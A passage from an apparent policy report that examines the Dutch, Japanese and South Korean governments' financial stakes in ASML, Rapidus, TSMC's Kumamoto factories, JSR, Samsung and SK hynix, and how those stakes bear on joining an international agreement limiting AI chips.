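ASML has committed to far fewer than 20,000 new jobs. *ASML begins building new 20,000-workplace Eindhoven campus* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the first phase should open in 2029 with room for at least 3,000 people. Most of them will move from ASML's existing sites, and later phases depend on demand for its machines. In January 2026, after a record year, the company also announced 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands, and nothing in Beethoven prevented this.

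It is hard to tell how much the programme influenced ASML's choice. The company said in March 2024 that it expected to grow significantly in the Netherlands if business conditions were good. It may therefore have wanted to build near Eindhoven all along and used the possibility of going abroad to get better roads and more housing. But the shortages it complained of were real, and it might have built less without a promise to address them.

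### How much the country depends on ASML

The cabinet's 2024 letter estimates that there are 2.5 full-time jobs at suppliers for each job at ASML. Eindhoven's mayor, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, put the number at 2.8, according to Techzine's *Can 2.5 billion euros keep ASML in the Netherlands?*. These ratios may exaggerate the number of Dutch jobs at stake. The cabinet's letter estimates that somewhat more than 53,000 people work in the Dutch chip industry. Even if they all worked for ASML or its suppliers, a ratio of 2.5 would leave only about 15,000 at ASML, but the company employed more than that in the Netherlands. Some of the supplier jobs must therefore be abroad or in firms that the cabinet did not count as part of the chip industry.

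The letter's figure of 784,000 jobs, a tenth of Dutch employment, covers the whole high-technology sector, so it is of little use for assessing ASML alone. The cabinet's 2025 letter put the combined revenue of the five largest Dutch chip companies at about €46 billion. ASML's sales in 2024 were €28.3 billion, around three-fifths of that. The company exports nearly all its machines, including some to chipmakers in China.

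ASML is large enough to affect the growth of the whole Dutch economy. In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew faster than expected, partly because of ASML, which played an important role, according to Engineers Online's *ASML stuwt Nederlandse economie, beurscijfers minder rooskleurig* (2026). In the same week ASML's shares fell sharply because investors worried about Intel's outlook and the amount of money going into AI. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, so such a fall affects the whole Amsterdam stock market and many Dutch savers. The state owns no shares in ASML, so the treasury loses nothing directly.

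The treasury's main direct interest is in ASML's taxes, which is why ministers mentioned its tax residence in their letter. Dutch companies pay 25.8 percent on most of their profits but only 9 percent on profits from their own innovations, which considerably lowers the bill for a company that does as much research as ASML. An agreement that reduced ASML's profits would therefore cost the treasury less than it would at the normal rate. Any lost income tax from its staff and suppliers would add to that cost.

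Politicians speak of ASML as a national champion. Omroep Brabant's *Kabinet benadrukt 'geopolitieke sleutelpositie' ASML in Miljoenennota* (2026) reports that the government's September 2026 budget papers described the company as globally important and cited Beethoven as an example of a successful investment. Dijsselbloem promised that the city would do everything it could for ASML, according to Nieuws.nl's *Burgemeester Eindhoven* (2026).

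But not everyone in Eindhoven wants ASML to grow quickly. In October 2026 PRO, the city's largest party, asked how ASML viewed the housing shortage, now that it was building a campus for 20,000 people while the full electricity grid was delaying new homes (Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026)). Some residents might welcome slower growth if nobody lost a job over it.

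### Who needs whom

ASML has the better bargaining position when it decides where to grow, because it can build its next factory in another country, while the government cannot move a railway station to another region. ASML already has plants in the United States, Germany and Taiwan. Building the campus in phases strengthens its position further, because it can ask for better conditions before it commits to each phase. Up to 17,000 workplaces remain undecided. By 2025 its new chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said he needed clarity within two to three years about the conditions for growth in the Netherlands, according to an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025). Beethoven, then about a year old, had not provided that clarity.

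ASML's suppliers and staff tie it to the region too. Its machines need parts from many specialised firms, a good number of them nearby. Its engineers have homes and families around Eindhoven. ASML can move whole teams to a new campus a few kilometres away, as it plans to do in the first phase, while a factory abroad would mean splitting teams up or hiring from scratch. Its complaints about housing and congestion also suggest that it wanted to grow there. In late 2025 the government told the Tweede Kamer that it had no direct signs of companies leaving the region over the power grid or limits on nitrogen emissions.

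These ties make it hard for ASML to leave, but ASML and its suppliers can still add capacity elsewhere. In September 2026 the state investor Invest International put €15 million into KMWE, an Eindhoven supplier of ASML, partly so that it could expand production in Malaysia (Omroep Brabant's *Overheid investeert 15 miljoen euro in toeleverancier ASML* (2026)). The investment is small, but it shows that Dutch public money sometimes helps the supply chain expand abroad.

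ASML would have few places to move to if nearly all industrial countries joined an AI agreement, but the company could still cancel the later phases of its campus if chipmakers ordered fewer machines.

In that case most of Beethoven would keep its value, because about €1.48 billion of the budget is for transport and housing in a region with crowded roads and too few homes. The training money is at greater risk, although a technician who has learned to build chipmaking machines can find other work. The largest Dutch losses would probably be in taxes and jobs, and the country would have faced those even without Beethoven.

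## Japan: part-owner of Rapidus and subsidiser of TSMC in Kumamoto

Unlike the Dutch government, the Japanese government owns shares in a chip manufacturer. It is the largest shareholder in Rapidus, which hopes to run an advanced foundry on Hokkaido, and it has supplied most of the company's money. It has also promised the Taiwanese foundry TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $7.7 billion) for two factories in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. In return, it asked for commitments on production instead of shares.

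An AI agreement would affect these investments differently. Rapidus has not started mass production, so for now it could lose only sales it hopes to make. TSMC's first Kumamoto factory has been producing chips since late 2024.

### How many votes the state has in Rapidus

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) invests in Rapidus through a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In February 2026 the agency bought shares for ¥100 billion and 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). Eight of those companies, including Toyota and SoftBank, had earlier invested ¥7.3 billion. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports that the agency invested another ¥150 billion in June.

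The agency holds three kinds of shares, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*. Most are non-voting shares that can gain votes if the business deteriorates. The rest are ordinary voting shares and one golden share.

Under METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the company's business plan, the agency's share of the votes in normal times may be at most one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder's. The agency has 11.5 percent, so the largest private shareholder presumably has 10.5 percent. The agency's votes come from about ¥23 billion of ordinary shares, and its other ¥227 billion or so carries no votes.

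METI kept the state's votes low so that managers could decide quickly, and because it feared that political and diplomatic complications could put off customers and lenders. But the agency's shares have the same economic terms as everyone else's, including dividends and a claim on any assets left if the company closes. The state therefore bears losses in proportion to all its shares, not only those with votes.

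The agency can claim more votes in an emergency. METI's *指摘事項等*, which lists the ministry's requirements for the shares, recognises three kinds:

- Rapidus is likely to become insolvent even after trying to improve its business.
- Its main executives are unable to work for a long period.
- It has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

Talks with the company must also have offered no realistic prospect of improvement. The agency's votes can then rise to match its share of the capital. That share can be estimated from the total Rapidus had raised after the June investment, which was ¥424.95 billion according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026).

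| | State's investment | Private investment | State's share of capital | Votes in normal times | Reported limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After February 2026 | ¥100 billion | ¥175 billion | 36% | 11.5% | 40% |
| After June 2026 | ¥250 billion | ¥175 billion | 59% | 11.5% | 60% |

METI would like the agency to have two-thirds of the votes in an emergency, because special shareholder resolutions require that many. It is not there yet. The ministry plans to invest another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). If private companies added nothing, the state would then own about 79 percent of the capital. If they reached METI's target of around ¥1 trillion, it would own about 39 percent. (Both estimates assume that later investors pay the same price per share.)

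These rules weaken the argument that a state can easily restrain a firm it owns. The Japanese state has provided more than half of Rapidus's capital but normally holds about a ninth of the votes. If a treaty reduced Rapidus's orders, the state could claim more votes only once the company was close to insolvency.

### What the golden share can block

The golden share gives the state a veto over 13 types of decision, which METI's requirements set out in detail. In summary, the state can block Rapidus from:

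- dissolving, merging, splitting up, or handing over all or an important part of its business;
- changing its stated purpose, its governance structure, the number of shares it may issue, the limits on transferring them or the rights attached to each class;
- issuing new shares or rights to shares, consolidating existing ones, or reducing its capital;
- approving a transfer of its shares to someone else;
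- buying shares in other companies or setting up subsidiaries;
- appointing or dismissing directors, if any private shareholder has at least 5 percent of the votes;
- disposing of core technology, or making or changing contracts about it, where this could seriously affect the business;
- changing which of these decisions need the board's approval.

The condition for vetoing directors is met if the largest private shareholder has 10.5 percent. If shareholders are deadlocked over directors, new shares or the changes needed for a stock-market listing, the agency can also settle the matter itself after consulting the company and the other shareholders.

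The list does not include how many chips Rapidus makes, what it charges or whom it sells to, so the government would need a law or the company's cooperation to enforce a treaty's limit on AI chips. But the golden share would help stop Rapidus from escaping the treaty by moving abroad, since the company needs the government's consent to set up a foreign subsidiary or transfer its core technology. Rapidus can therefore hardly pressure the government by saying that it might expand elsewhere, as ASML did.

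### How much public money Rapidus gets

Most of the state's support is for research. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* gives yearly limits that add up to ¥2.354 trillion for fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2026 (April 2022 to March 2027). METI commissions this research from Rapidus and pays for it under contract, though many press reports call the payments subsidies.

| Support (billions of yen) | Approved or invested by June 2026 | Planned |
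|---|---|---|
| Research, fiscal 2022–2025 | 1,722.5 | |
| Research, fiscal 2026 | 631.5 | |
| Research, fiscal 2027 | | about 300 |
| Shares | 250 | 400 |
| Loan guarantees | | no sum set |
| **Total** | **2,604** | **about 700** |

This table explains most of the differences between press reports. Jiji Press's figure of roughly ¥2.4 trillion covers research alone. The ¥2.6 trillion that the broadcaster NHK reported, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), also includes the shares. METI's plan also gives a figure of about ¥2.6 trillion, but it covers research alone and seems to include fiscal 2027.

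Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) gives the planned research money for 2027 and the targets for private funding: about ¥1 trillion in shares and more than ¥2 trillion in loans. METI intends to guarantee some of the loans, so the state would repay those lenders if Rapidus could not. If the state guaranteed half of ¥2 trillion in loans, it could lose up to ¥1 trillion, more than the ¥650 billion it will have spent on shares by fiscal 2029.

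The state is also considering exchanging assets it owns at Rapidus's site for more shares. It probably owns them because it paid for the research there. The totals above don't include this exchange.

None of the planned money is certain. METI has asked for ¥150 billion in its fiscal 2027 budget to buy Rapidus shares, and hopes to request ¥150 billion for 2028 and ¥100 billion for 2029. The Diet considers the budget for such support each year, so Japan could stop paying without any formal withdrawal. But Rapidus would then struggle to build the factory that the earlier money was for. Under METI's plan, the company needs more than ¥4 trillion for its first generation of chips and at least ¥3 trillion for the next ones.

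### A factory in search of customers

Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips between October 2027 and March 2028. ("2-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip.) In April 2026 METI judged that research was on schedule. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) reports that Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had reached the stage of rough price estimates with about ten.

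None of these talks had produced a firm commitment to buy in volume by July, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October Rapidus announced that it would work with 17 companies, including the design-software firm Synopsys, to help customers design chips, but these companies are not themselves buyers. An investment director quoted in 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese site's version of a Reuters report, thought the announcement showed progress but did not prove that the business was viable.

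Potential Rapidus customers have good reason to hesitate. One executive told Reuters that a company already using TSMC could not move all its production to Rapidus, because it might be unable to return to TSMC if Rapidus failed. But TSMC cannot serve everyone. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market but sees room for Rapidus among customers whose orders are too small to get priority.

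Rapidus may also have a technical problem. It has made working 2-nanometre transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, but is reportedly having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, which could delay mass production (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). Ten days before that article appeared, a company spokesperson said that Rapidus was keeping to its schedule and that details of its research were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

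Even if all goes well, the state will wait years for a return. Rapidus expects its operations to bring in more cash than they use from around fiscal 2029. It hopes to list on the stock market around fiscal 2031, which would make it much easier for the state to sell its shares. METI's outside advisers approved Rapidus's strategy for finding customers but acknowledged that none were assured yet, according to METI's *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）*.

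### Owning part of a firm with no sales to lose

An AI agreement reached in 2027 would cost the Japanese treasury little or no tax revenue from Rapidus, because the company would have no profits to tax. The government would lose value on its shares in the company, along with the benefits it hoped to get from its research funding, mainly a domestic supply of advanced chips.

The value of the state's shares depends on the chance that Rapidus succeeds. Suppose Rapidus has a 25 percent chance of success and would be worth ¥2 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The company is then worth ¥500 billion. If an agreement reduced the chance to 15 percent, the company's value would fall to ¥300 billion, and the state, which holds 59 percent of the capital, would lose about ¥118 billion. An agreement could cost the state less if Rapidus was already less likely to succeed.

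But Rapidus is unusually exposed to limits on AI chips, because METI plans for it to seek orders first from companies that design custom chips for AI data centres, and only later from makers of cars, robots and other devices.

According to METI's *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), the ¥150 billion from June is for equipment to make 2-nanometre chips and for research on the next generation, 1.4-nanometre chips. Under the MIRI draft's limits on chip research, the state might own most of a company that could not legally develop its next product.

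If Rapidus failed, the political loss could be larger than the financial one. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus a "national project that must succeed" in February and said in June that its success was a matter of national interest. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is relying on it to revive the country's chip industry. They would find it hard to accept an agreement that made failure more likely.

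If Rapidus were already failing, though, an agreement might give ministers a respectable reason to stop funding it. Referring to a state-backed fund for promoting Japanese culture abroad that had lost money, one government official told Reuters that it would take ten years to know whether the project had worked, and that nobody could take responsibility for it.

Few voters would lose their jobs. In December 2025 Rapidus employed around 950 people in Hokkaido, including agency workers. Another 2,200 to 2,400 worked on the construction site on an average day in February 2026, and 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites nearby. These jobs and companies matter to the city of Chitose, where the factory is, but Japan's economy depends on Rapidus far less than the Dutch economy depends on ASML.

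How much Japan would lose from an agreement depends on when it is made. Before mass production starts, Japan would mostly be giving up the hope that Rapidus will succeed, and it could still save some of the money it has not yet spent. By 2030 Rapidus might have customers, profits and state-guaranteed loans, so the treasury would have much more to lose. Rapidus might also have failed by then, leaving little to protect.

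### TSMC's two factories in Kumamoto

TSMC's Kumamoto factories belong to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM). TSMC owns most of JASM, according to DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026). Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso also own shares, according to Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*. The Japanese government owns no shares in JASM.

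The government promised up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first Kumamoto factory in 2022 and up to ¥732 billion for the second in February 2024. At the first factory's opening, Ken Saito, then economy minister, justified the spending by citing the need for a secure supply of advanced chips and competition from other governments' subsidies (Mochizuki, 2024, *Japan kicks in another $4.8 billion for TSMC plant*).

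The money comes from a ¥2.17 trillion fund run by NEDO, a state agency that supports industrial technology. The fund covers up to half of the eligible cost of a chip factory. By March 2026 it had paid out about ¥831 billion to all recipients. The maximum grants in METI's list add up to almost the whole fund, and TSMC's share is 56 percent. The rest is for memory makers, including up to ¥713 billion for Micron's factories in Hiroshima. These factories make DRAM chips, which manufacturers stack to form high-bandwidth memory.

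Until 2026, an AI agreement would hardly have affected the Kumamoto factories. The first factory mainly makes chips for cars, camera sensors and industrial equipment. TSMC planned to make 6- to 12-nanometre chips at the second, which are several generations behind the best AI processors.

In February 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told Takaichi that the second factory would make 3-nanometre chips instead, which would be the first made in Japan. Wei described the technology as a foundation for the country's AI business, according to Jiji Press' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips in Kumamoto*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) cites the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun's figure of $17 billion for the total investment. Japan is therefore now subsidising a factory that could make AI processors, although it could also make phone chips.

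METI approved the new plan in October. The second factory will start with 6,000 wafers a month instead of 48,000, and production should begin in December 2028, about a year later than first planned, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). METI attributed the lower output to the switch to higher-performance chips. It also let TSMC cut the first factory's planned output from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000 and drop that factory's more advanced chips.

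TSMC wants to expand the second factory if it gets more aid. Taiwan's government approved a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month in March (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*), so the remaining 9,000 may depend on Japanese money. METI has requested funds in the fiscal 2027 budget. Kumamoto's governor, Takashi Kimura, welcomed the project as encouraging for the region's recovery, and he would probably object if a treaty stopped the expansion.

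### What TSMC must do in return

TSMC has to produce chips at each factory for at least ten years. It also has to help keep domestic supply stable, for example by raising output in a shortage, under the law summarised in METI's *特定高度情報通信技術活用システムの開発供給及び導入の促進に関する法律及び国立研究開発法人新エネルギー・産業技術総合開発機構法の一部を改正する法律の概要*. The summary does not specify how much output must rise.

METI's guidance requires the company to get the ministry's approval before it reduces capacity, makes less advanced chips, delays the start of production or shortens the production period. If the company breaks the conditions, METI can revoke its approval of the plan and the state can demand its money back. NEDO's grant rules, *特定半導体基金事業費助成金交付規程* (2022), normally add a surcharge of 10.95 percent a year to the repayment.

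A treaty would not necessarily conflict with TSMC's ten-year duty. Under the MIRI draft, the first factory could keep making car chips and selling them freely within the treaty area. If the second factory reached a limit on AI chips, it could fill the rest of its capacity with phone chips. Only a halt to all production at a factory would clearly prevent TSMC from meeting the duty.

The duty to raise output in a shortage is less compatible with a treaty that caps AI chips worldwide, because the cap would itself create a shortage. Japanese buyers might then ask why a factory their taxes helped build was not making more chips, but the treaty would forbid it to.

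METI could resolve this fairly easily. It has already allowed TSMC to reduce the second factory's planned output by seven-eighths, so it could presumably allow another reduction to comply with a treaty. NEDO's rules also require companies with multi-year grants to follow its instructions if a change in the government's budget or policy requires altering the grant.

If METI did revoke a grant, it could decide how much TSMC had to repay. It could also waive the surcharge by stating that changed circumstances had made all or part of the project unnecessary. Demanding repayment from TSMC for obeying a treaty that Japan had chosen to join would be odd, and might discourage other foreign companies from investing.

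The legal conditions are therefore unlikely to stop Japan from ratifying an agreement. If it ratified one, Japan would have paid for up to half of a factory and would get fewer AI chips from it than it wanted. TSMC and its partners would bear the lost profits, though Japan would lose the tax on them.

Future grants may give the state a more direct interest in profits. For grants that NEDO has decided on since August 2025, companies must pay back part of their earnings if the project makes a substantial profit. This rule does not apply to changes to older grants, so it covers the extra aid for the second factory only if that aid counts as a new grant. In that case, a treaty that reduced the factory's profits could also reduce the repayment.

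### The toolmakers and JSR

In Japan, a ban on selling chipmaking machines to non-parties would most harm companies in which the state has no significant shareholding. Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and Screen, which makes machines for cleaning wafers, are all listed and have mainly private shareholders. Public bodies such as the central bank and the state pension fund own some of their shares indirectly through broad stock market investments, but this gives the government no special control over the companies.

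The fund that supports TSMC does not pay for factories that make chipmaking machines or materials, although other programmes can. If the toolmakers lost sales, the government would lose mainly tax revenue and jobs, as the Dutch government would if ASML did. METI would hear about the lost sales quickly because it supports the industry and licenses its exports.

Rapidus gives the government some indirect ties to Japan's toolmakers. It buys machines for its factory on Hokkaido, and Minamikawa expects a successful Japanese foundry to benefit the country's equipment and materials makers. Canon also owns shares in Rapidus, according to Tom's Hardware. But sales to Rapidus could replace only a small part of what the toolmakers sell abroad.

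The state has a much larger stake in JSR, a leading maker of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before lithography. In 2024 Japan Investment Corporation, a fund owned almost entirely by the government, bought JSR for about ¥900 billion and took it off the stock market. That is more than three times what the state has paid for its shares in Rapidus, though banks lent part of the money for the JSR purchase. The fund wanted to help Japan's materials companies merge and grow, and to list JSR again later.

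JSR already has customers, and the fund controls it, so this stake is closer to ordinary state ownership than the one in Rapidus. A ban on selling chips and machines would not cover photoresist, so JSR would lose sales only if its customers made fewer wafers. A factory that switched from AI processors to phone chips would still need JSR's products.

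## South Korea: tax credits for Samsung and SK hynix

South Korea supports its chipmakers mainly by taxing them less. Samsung and SK hynix get tax credits worth a fifth of what they spend on chipmaking equipment and a larger share of some research spending. The government has no golden share in either firm, but it depends heavily on their taxes. The finance ministry expects the two to earn a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won (about $470 billion) in 2026, seven times as much as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026).

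### From 8 percent to 20

The "K-Chips Act" is a nickname for amendments to the Restriction of Special Taxation Act, which contains many of the country's tax breaks. Some media outlets used the name for the 2023 revision because it responded to the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmaking, according to the IEA's *Revised Act on Restriction on Special Cases Concerning Taxation*. Reporters used it again for the 2025 amendments.

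Parliament approved two sets of amendments, in March 2023 and February 2025, that raised the investment tax credit for chip plants. The Taipei Times reported the 2023 rates, and The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025) gives the 2025 rates.

| Credit on plant spending | Before | March 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 8% | 15% | 20% |
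| Small and medium-sized firms | 16% | 25% | 30% |

The current rates cover investments from January 2025 to the end of 2029, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*. A firm that invests more than its average for the previous three years gets an extra 10 percent credit on the excess. Land and buildings generally don't count, so the credit mostly goes toward machines. When Samsung buys a lithography machine from ASML for a Korean factory, the Korean government may in effect pay a fifth of the price.

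The credit for chip research is higher than the credit for plants. It is 30 to 40 percent for larger firms and 40 to 50 percent for small ones, according to Invest Korea's *Tax Deductions for Koreans and Foreigners*, and it lasts until the end of 2031. Since 2025 the credit for plants has also covered research facilities.

In August 2026 the government proposed further changes, which Samil PwC's *MOFE Announces Korea's 2026 tax reform proposals* (2026) describes. One would multiply the credits by up to 1.5 outside the Seoul metropolitan area, so a large chipmaker in the most favoured regions would get a 30 percent credit on equipment. SK hynix's factories in Cheongju would probably benefit, but Samsung's in Pyeongtaek would gain little or nothing because they are in the capital region. Another proposal would end the credit earlier for older technologies, starting in 2027.

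The government also proposed a new credit for each unit that a firm produces and sells in Korea. The National Assembly passed it on 2 December, with semiconductors among seven eligible fields, according to News1's *'전기차 국내생산 세액공제 신설' 조특법 개정안 본회의 통과* (2026). The credit may do little for Samsung and SK hynix, because they export most of what they make and the government designed it for products whose domestic manufacturing base is still weak. In August officials had not yet decided whether it would cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to 박 (2026), in *[8·3세제개편]'한국판 IRA' 시동…반도체·로봇·배터리 등 생산기업에 세제 혜택*. A firm also cannot claim both this credit and the investment credit for the same equipment.

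### Ten trillion won of equipment

At a 20 percent rate, a large chipmaker that spends 10 trillion won (about $7.5 billion) on eligible equipment earns a tax credit of 2 trillion won. The finance ministry once used the same sum to advertise an earlier, less generous version of the credit. Park, in *If Large Corporations Invest 10 Trillion in Semiconductor Facilities*, reported that a firm buying machinery for memory chips would get up to 1 trillion won, instead of the previous 300 billion.

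The firm can use the credit only against tax it owes, and a minimum tax limits how much it can use in one year. The ordinary tax rate on large profits is 25 percent, but a large firm must pay at least 17 percent of nearly all its taxable profit, whatever its credits, according to PwC. Credits can therefore lower its tax rate by at most about eight percentage points.

The results for three levels of profit follow, in trillions of won. They leave out the lower rates on the first few hundred billion won and any other credits the firm may have.

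| Taxable profit | Tax before credit | Minimum tax | Credit used | Tax paid | Credit left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6.8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The firm needs a taxable profit of 25 trillion won to use the whole credit at once. It can carry any unused credit forward for ten years, and a bill that the Assembly took up in September 2025 would extend this to 20, according to Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Assembly Considers Bill to Partially Amend Special Tax Measures Act* (2025). A longer period helps memory makers because their profits swing widely. SK hynix and Samsung's chip division both lost money in 2023.

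The credit may be worth less than its face value. South Korea charges a 20 percent surtax on many tax reductions and spends the money on rural development. Unless an exemption applies, the firm would pay back 0.4 trillion won of its 2 trillion won credit.

Business groups object to the minimum tax. A report for the Korea Economic Research Institute, which belongs to a business association, argues that the 17 percent rate keeps large firms from benefiting fully from the K-Chips Act. It estimates that cutting the rate by one percentage point would raise corporate investment by about 2.2 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K Chips Act, 'Minimum Tax System' Must Be Revised to Revive Semiconductors*.

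### How a credit differs from a share

Unlike a shareholding, a tax credit costs the treasury most when the firm invests heavily and has large taxable profits, and little when the firm stops investing or makes a loss.

If an AI agreement led SK hynix to cancel a 10 trillion won equipment order, the treasury would save 2 trillion won in tax credits but lose the tax on whatever the equipment would have earned. At a 25 percent rate, the lost tax would exceed the saved credit only if those earnings were more than 8 trillion won in today's money, so cancelling a plant with poor prospects would leave the treasury better off. Japan would be in a different position if Rapidus cancelled a factory, because the state has already paid for much of the work and owns most of the capital.

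If an agreement caused a few bad years for memory makers, the treasury would collect little tax during those years and then less than usual in the recovery, because firms would be using credits they had carried forward. A firm that earned credits in 2029 could still be using them in 2039.

A firm must repay its tax credit with interest if strategic technologies, the advanced ones on a government list, account for half or less of a facility's operating time by the end of the third tax year after completion (PwC Korea, *Korean Tax Update*, 2025). A plant that switched from HBM to other advanced memory would probably pass this test, but one that switched to simple chips might not. A firm could then lose sales because of a treaty and also have to repay its credit, so the government would probably have to change the rule before it ratified the treaty.

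The credit gives the government no vote on the companies' boards, but it could offer a better rate to firms that complied with an agreement, or let the credit lapse after 2029.

### What Samsung and SK hynix save

When the 2025 amendments were before parliament, The Asia Business Daily's *'K Chips Act' Passes National Assembly Tax Subcommittee* estimated that Samsung could save about 2 trillion won a year and SK hynix about 500 billion. The article calls this a simple calculation based on the amendment and doesn't specify whether the figures cover only the increase of five percentage points or the whole 20 percent credit.

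If the estimate covers only the five-point rise, it implies that Samsung spends 40 trillion won a year on eligible equipment and SK hynix 10 trillion. If it covers the whole credit, it implies only 10 trillion and 2.5 trillion. Samsung's capital spending in 2024 was about 54 trillion won, mostly on chips, and SK hynix's was between 15 and 20 trillion. Some of that went on buildings and foreign plants, which earn no credit, but the five-point reading still fits far better.

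On that reading, the whole credit would be worth four times as much, or about 8 trillion won a year to Samsung and 2 trillion to SK hynix. They could not have used all of it in 2025. Their combined operating profit that year was 91 trillion won, and eight percent of that gives room for 7.3 trillion won of credits, including their research credits. The same calculation for 2026 gives room for about 51 trillion won. Operating profit is only a rough guide to taxable profit, since the firms earn some of it abroad. The boom therefore lets them use credits saved from worse years, at a time when the treasury can easily afford it.

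### Other public money

In January 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act on semiconductors. It gives the government a legal basis to help chip clusters with electricity, water and roads, and a special account to pay for this. Like Project Beethoven, the act helps firms by improving the places where they build.

The 2027 budget also increases direct spending. The government set aside 21.3 trillion won (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*) for three "megaprojects": semiconductors, AI data centres, and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The state is thus paying to expand both the supply of AI chips and the demand for them. An agreement that limited large computing clusters would affect the data centres first, and then the firms that sell them memory.

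The government also lends to the industry. Its National Growth Fund is meant to provide 150 trillion won over five years to chips, AI and other advanced industries, about half of it through the state-owned Korea Development Bank and the rest from private finance. Public money is at risk if borrowers cannot repay their loans. Samsung and SK hynix seem unlikely to default at present, but smaller suppliers could be in trouble much sooner if an AI treaty reduced orders.

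The National Pension Service, which manages South Korea's public pension fund, has held between 7 and 8 percent of both Samsung and SK hynix in recent years. The fund invests workers' contributions, so a fall in either company's share price would not directly affect the government's budget, but it would leave less money for future pensions.

The treasury's tax claim is much larger. If a firm lost 100 won of profit, the treasury would lose up to 25 won in tax, and shareholders would bear at least 75. A pension fund with 7.5 percent of the shares would lose between 5 and 6 won. Foreign investors, who own roughly half of each company, would lose several times as much as the pension fund.

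### How much revenue depends on memory chips

Chips made up about 12 percent of South Korean exports in early 2023, during a slump. Their share reached about a quarter in 2025 and has almost certainly risen since, because the 2026 boom has been much larger. Samsung and SK hynix account for most of these exports.

The two firms' share of tax revenue is harder to measure because companies pay much of their tax the year after they earn the profit. In the first half of 2026, Samsung paid 3.99 trillion won in corporate tax and SK hynix paid 7.22 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that the state collected 51.8 trillion won from all companies between January and July. The two firms paid a little over a fifth of that, but the comparison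 is rough because the periods differ by a month and the firms' figures may include some foreign tax.

Those payments were mostly on profits from 2025, before the largest gains (권, 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*). If all of the 638 trillion won in profits expected for 2026 were taxable in South Korea, the two firms would owe about 160 trillion won before credits and at least 108 trillion after them. They will owe less to the extent that they earn profits abroad. For comparison, the finance ministry expects corporate tax from all companies to reach 216.7 trillion won in 2027, when much of the tax on 2026 profits falls due.

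The boom also increases revenue from other taxes. The ministry raised its forecast for personal income tax revenue in 2026 partly because of bonuses at chipmakers and a special dividend from Samsung. This revenue would fall too if an agreement reduced the firms' profits.

South Korea recently had such a fall in tax revenue without any treaty. Corporate tax revenue dropped from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024 as the chip market slumped, which contributed heavily to the government's budget shortfall (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Finance officials therefore know what a bad year for Samsung and SK hynix costs the government and that it can withstand one. But memory prices recovered after that slump, and a treaty might keep sales down for much longer.

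The government has decided to save part of the windfall in a new Future Fund, which is expected to start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, nearly a quarter of that year's budget, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The main opposition party had wanted to repay debt instead, but agreed after winning tighter limits on how far ministers can change the fund's spending without parliament's approval (The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026)).

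The fund could make an AI agreement easier to accept, because ministers could draw on it while adjusting to lower chip revenue. But it is also supposed to pay for new industries and regional development. If mayors and ministries come to expect that money every year, more people will have a reason to want the boom to continue. Much would depend on how quickly the government spends the first 200 trillion won.

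### An industry or two firms?

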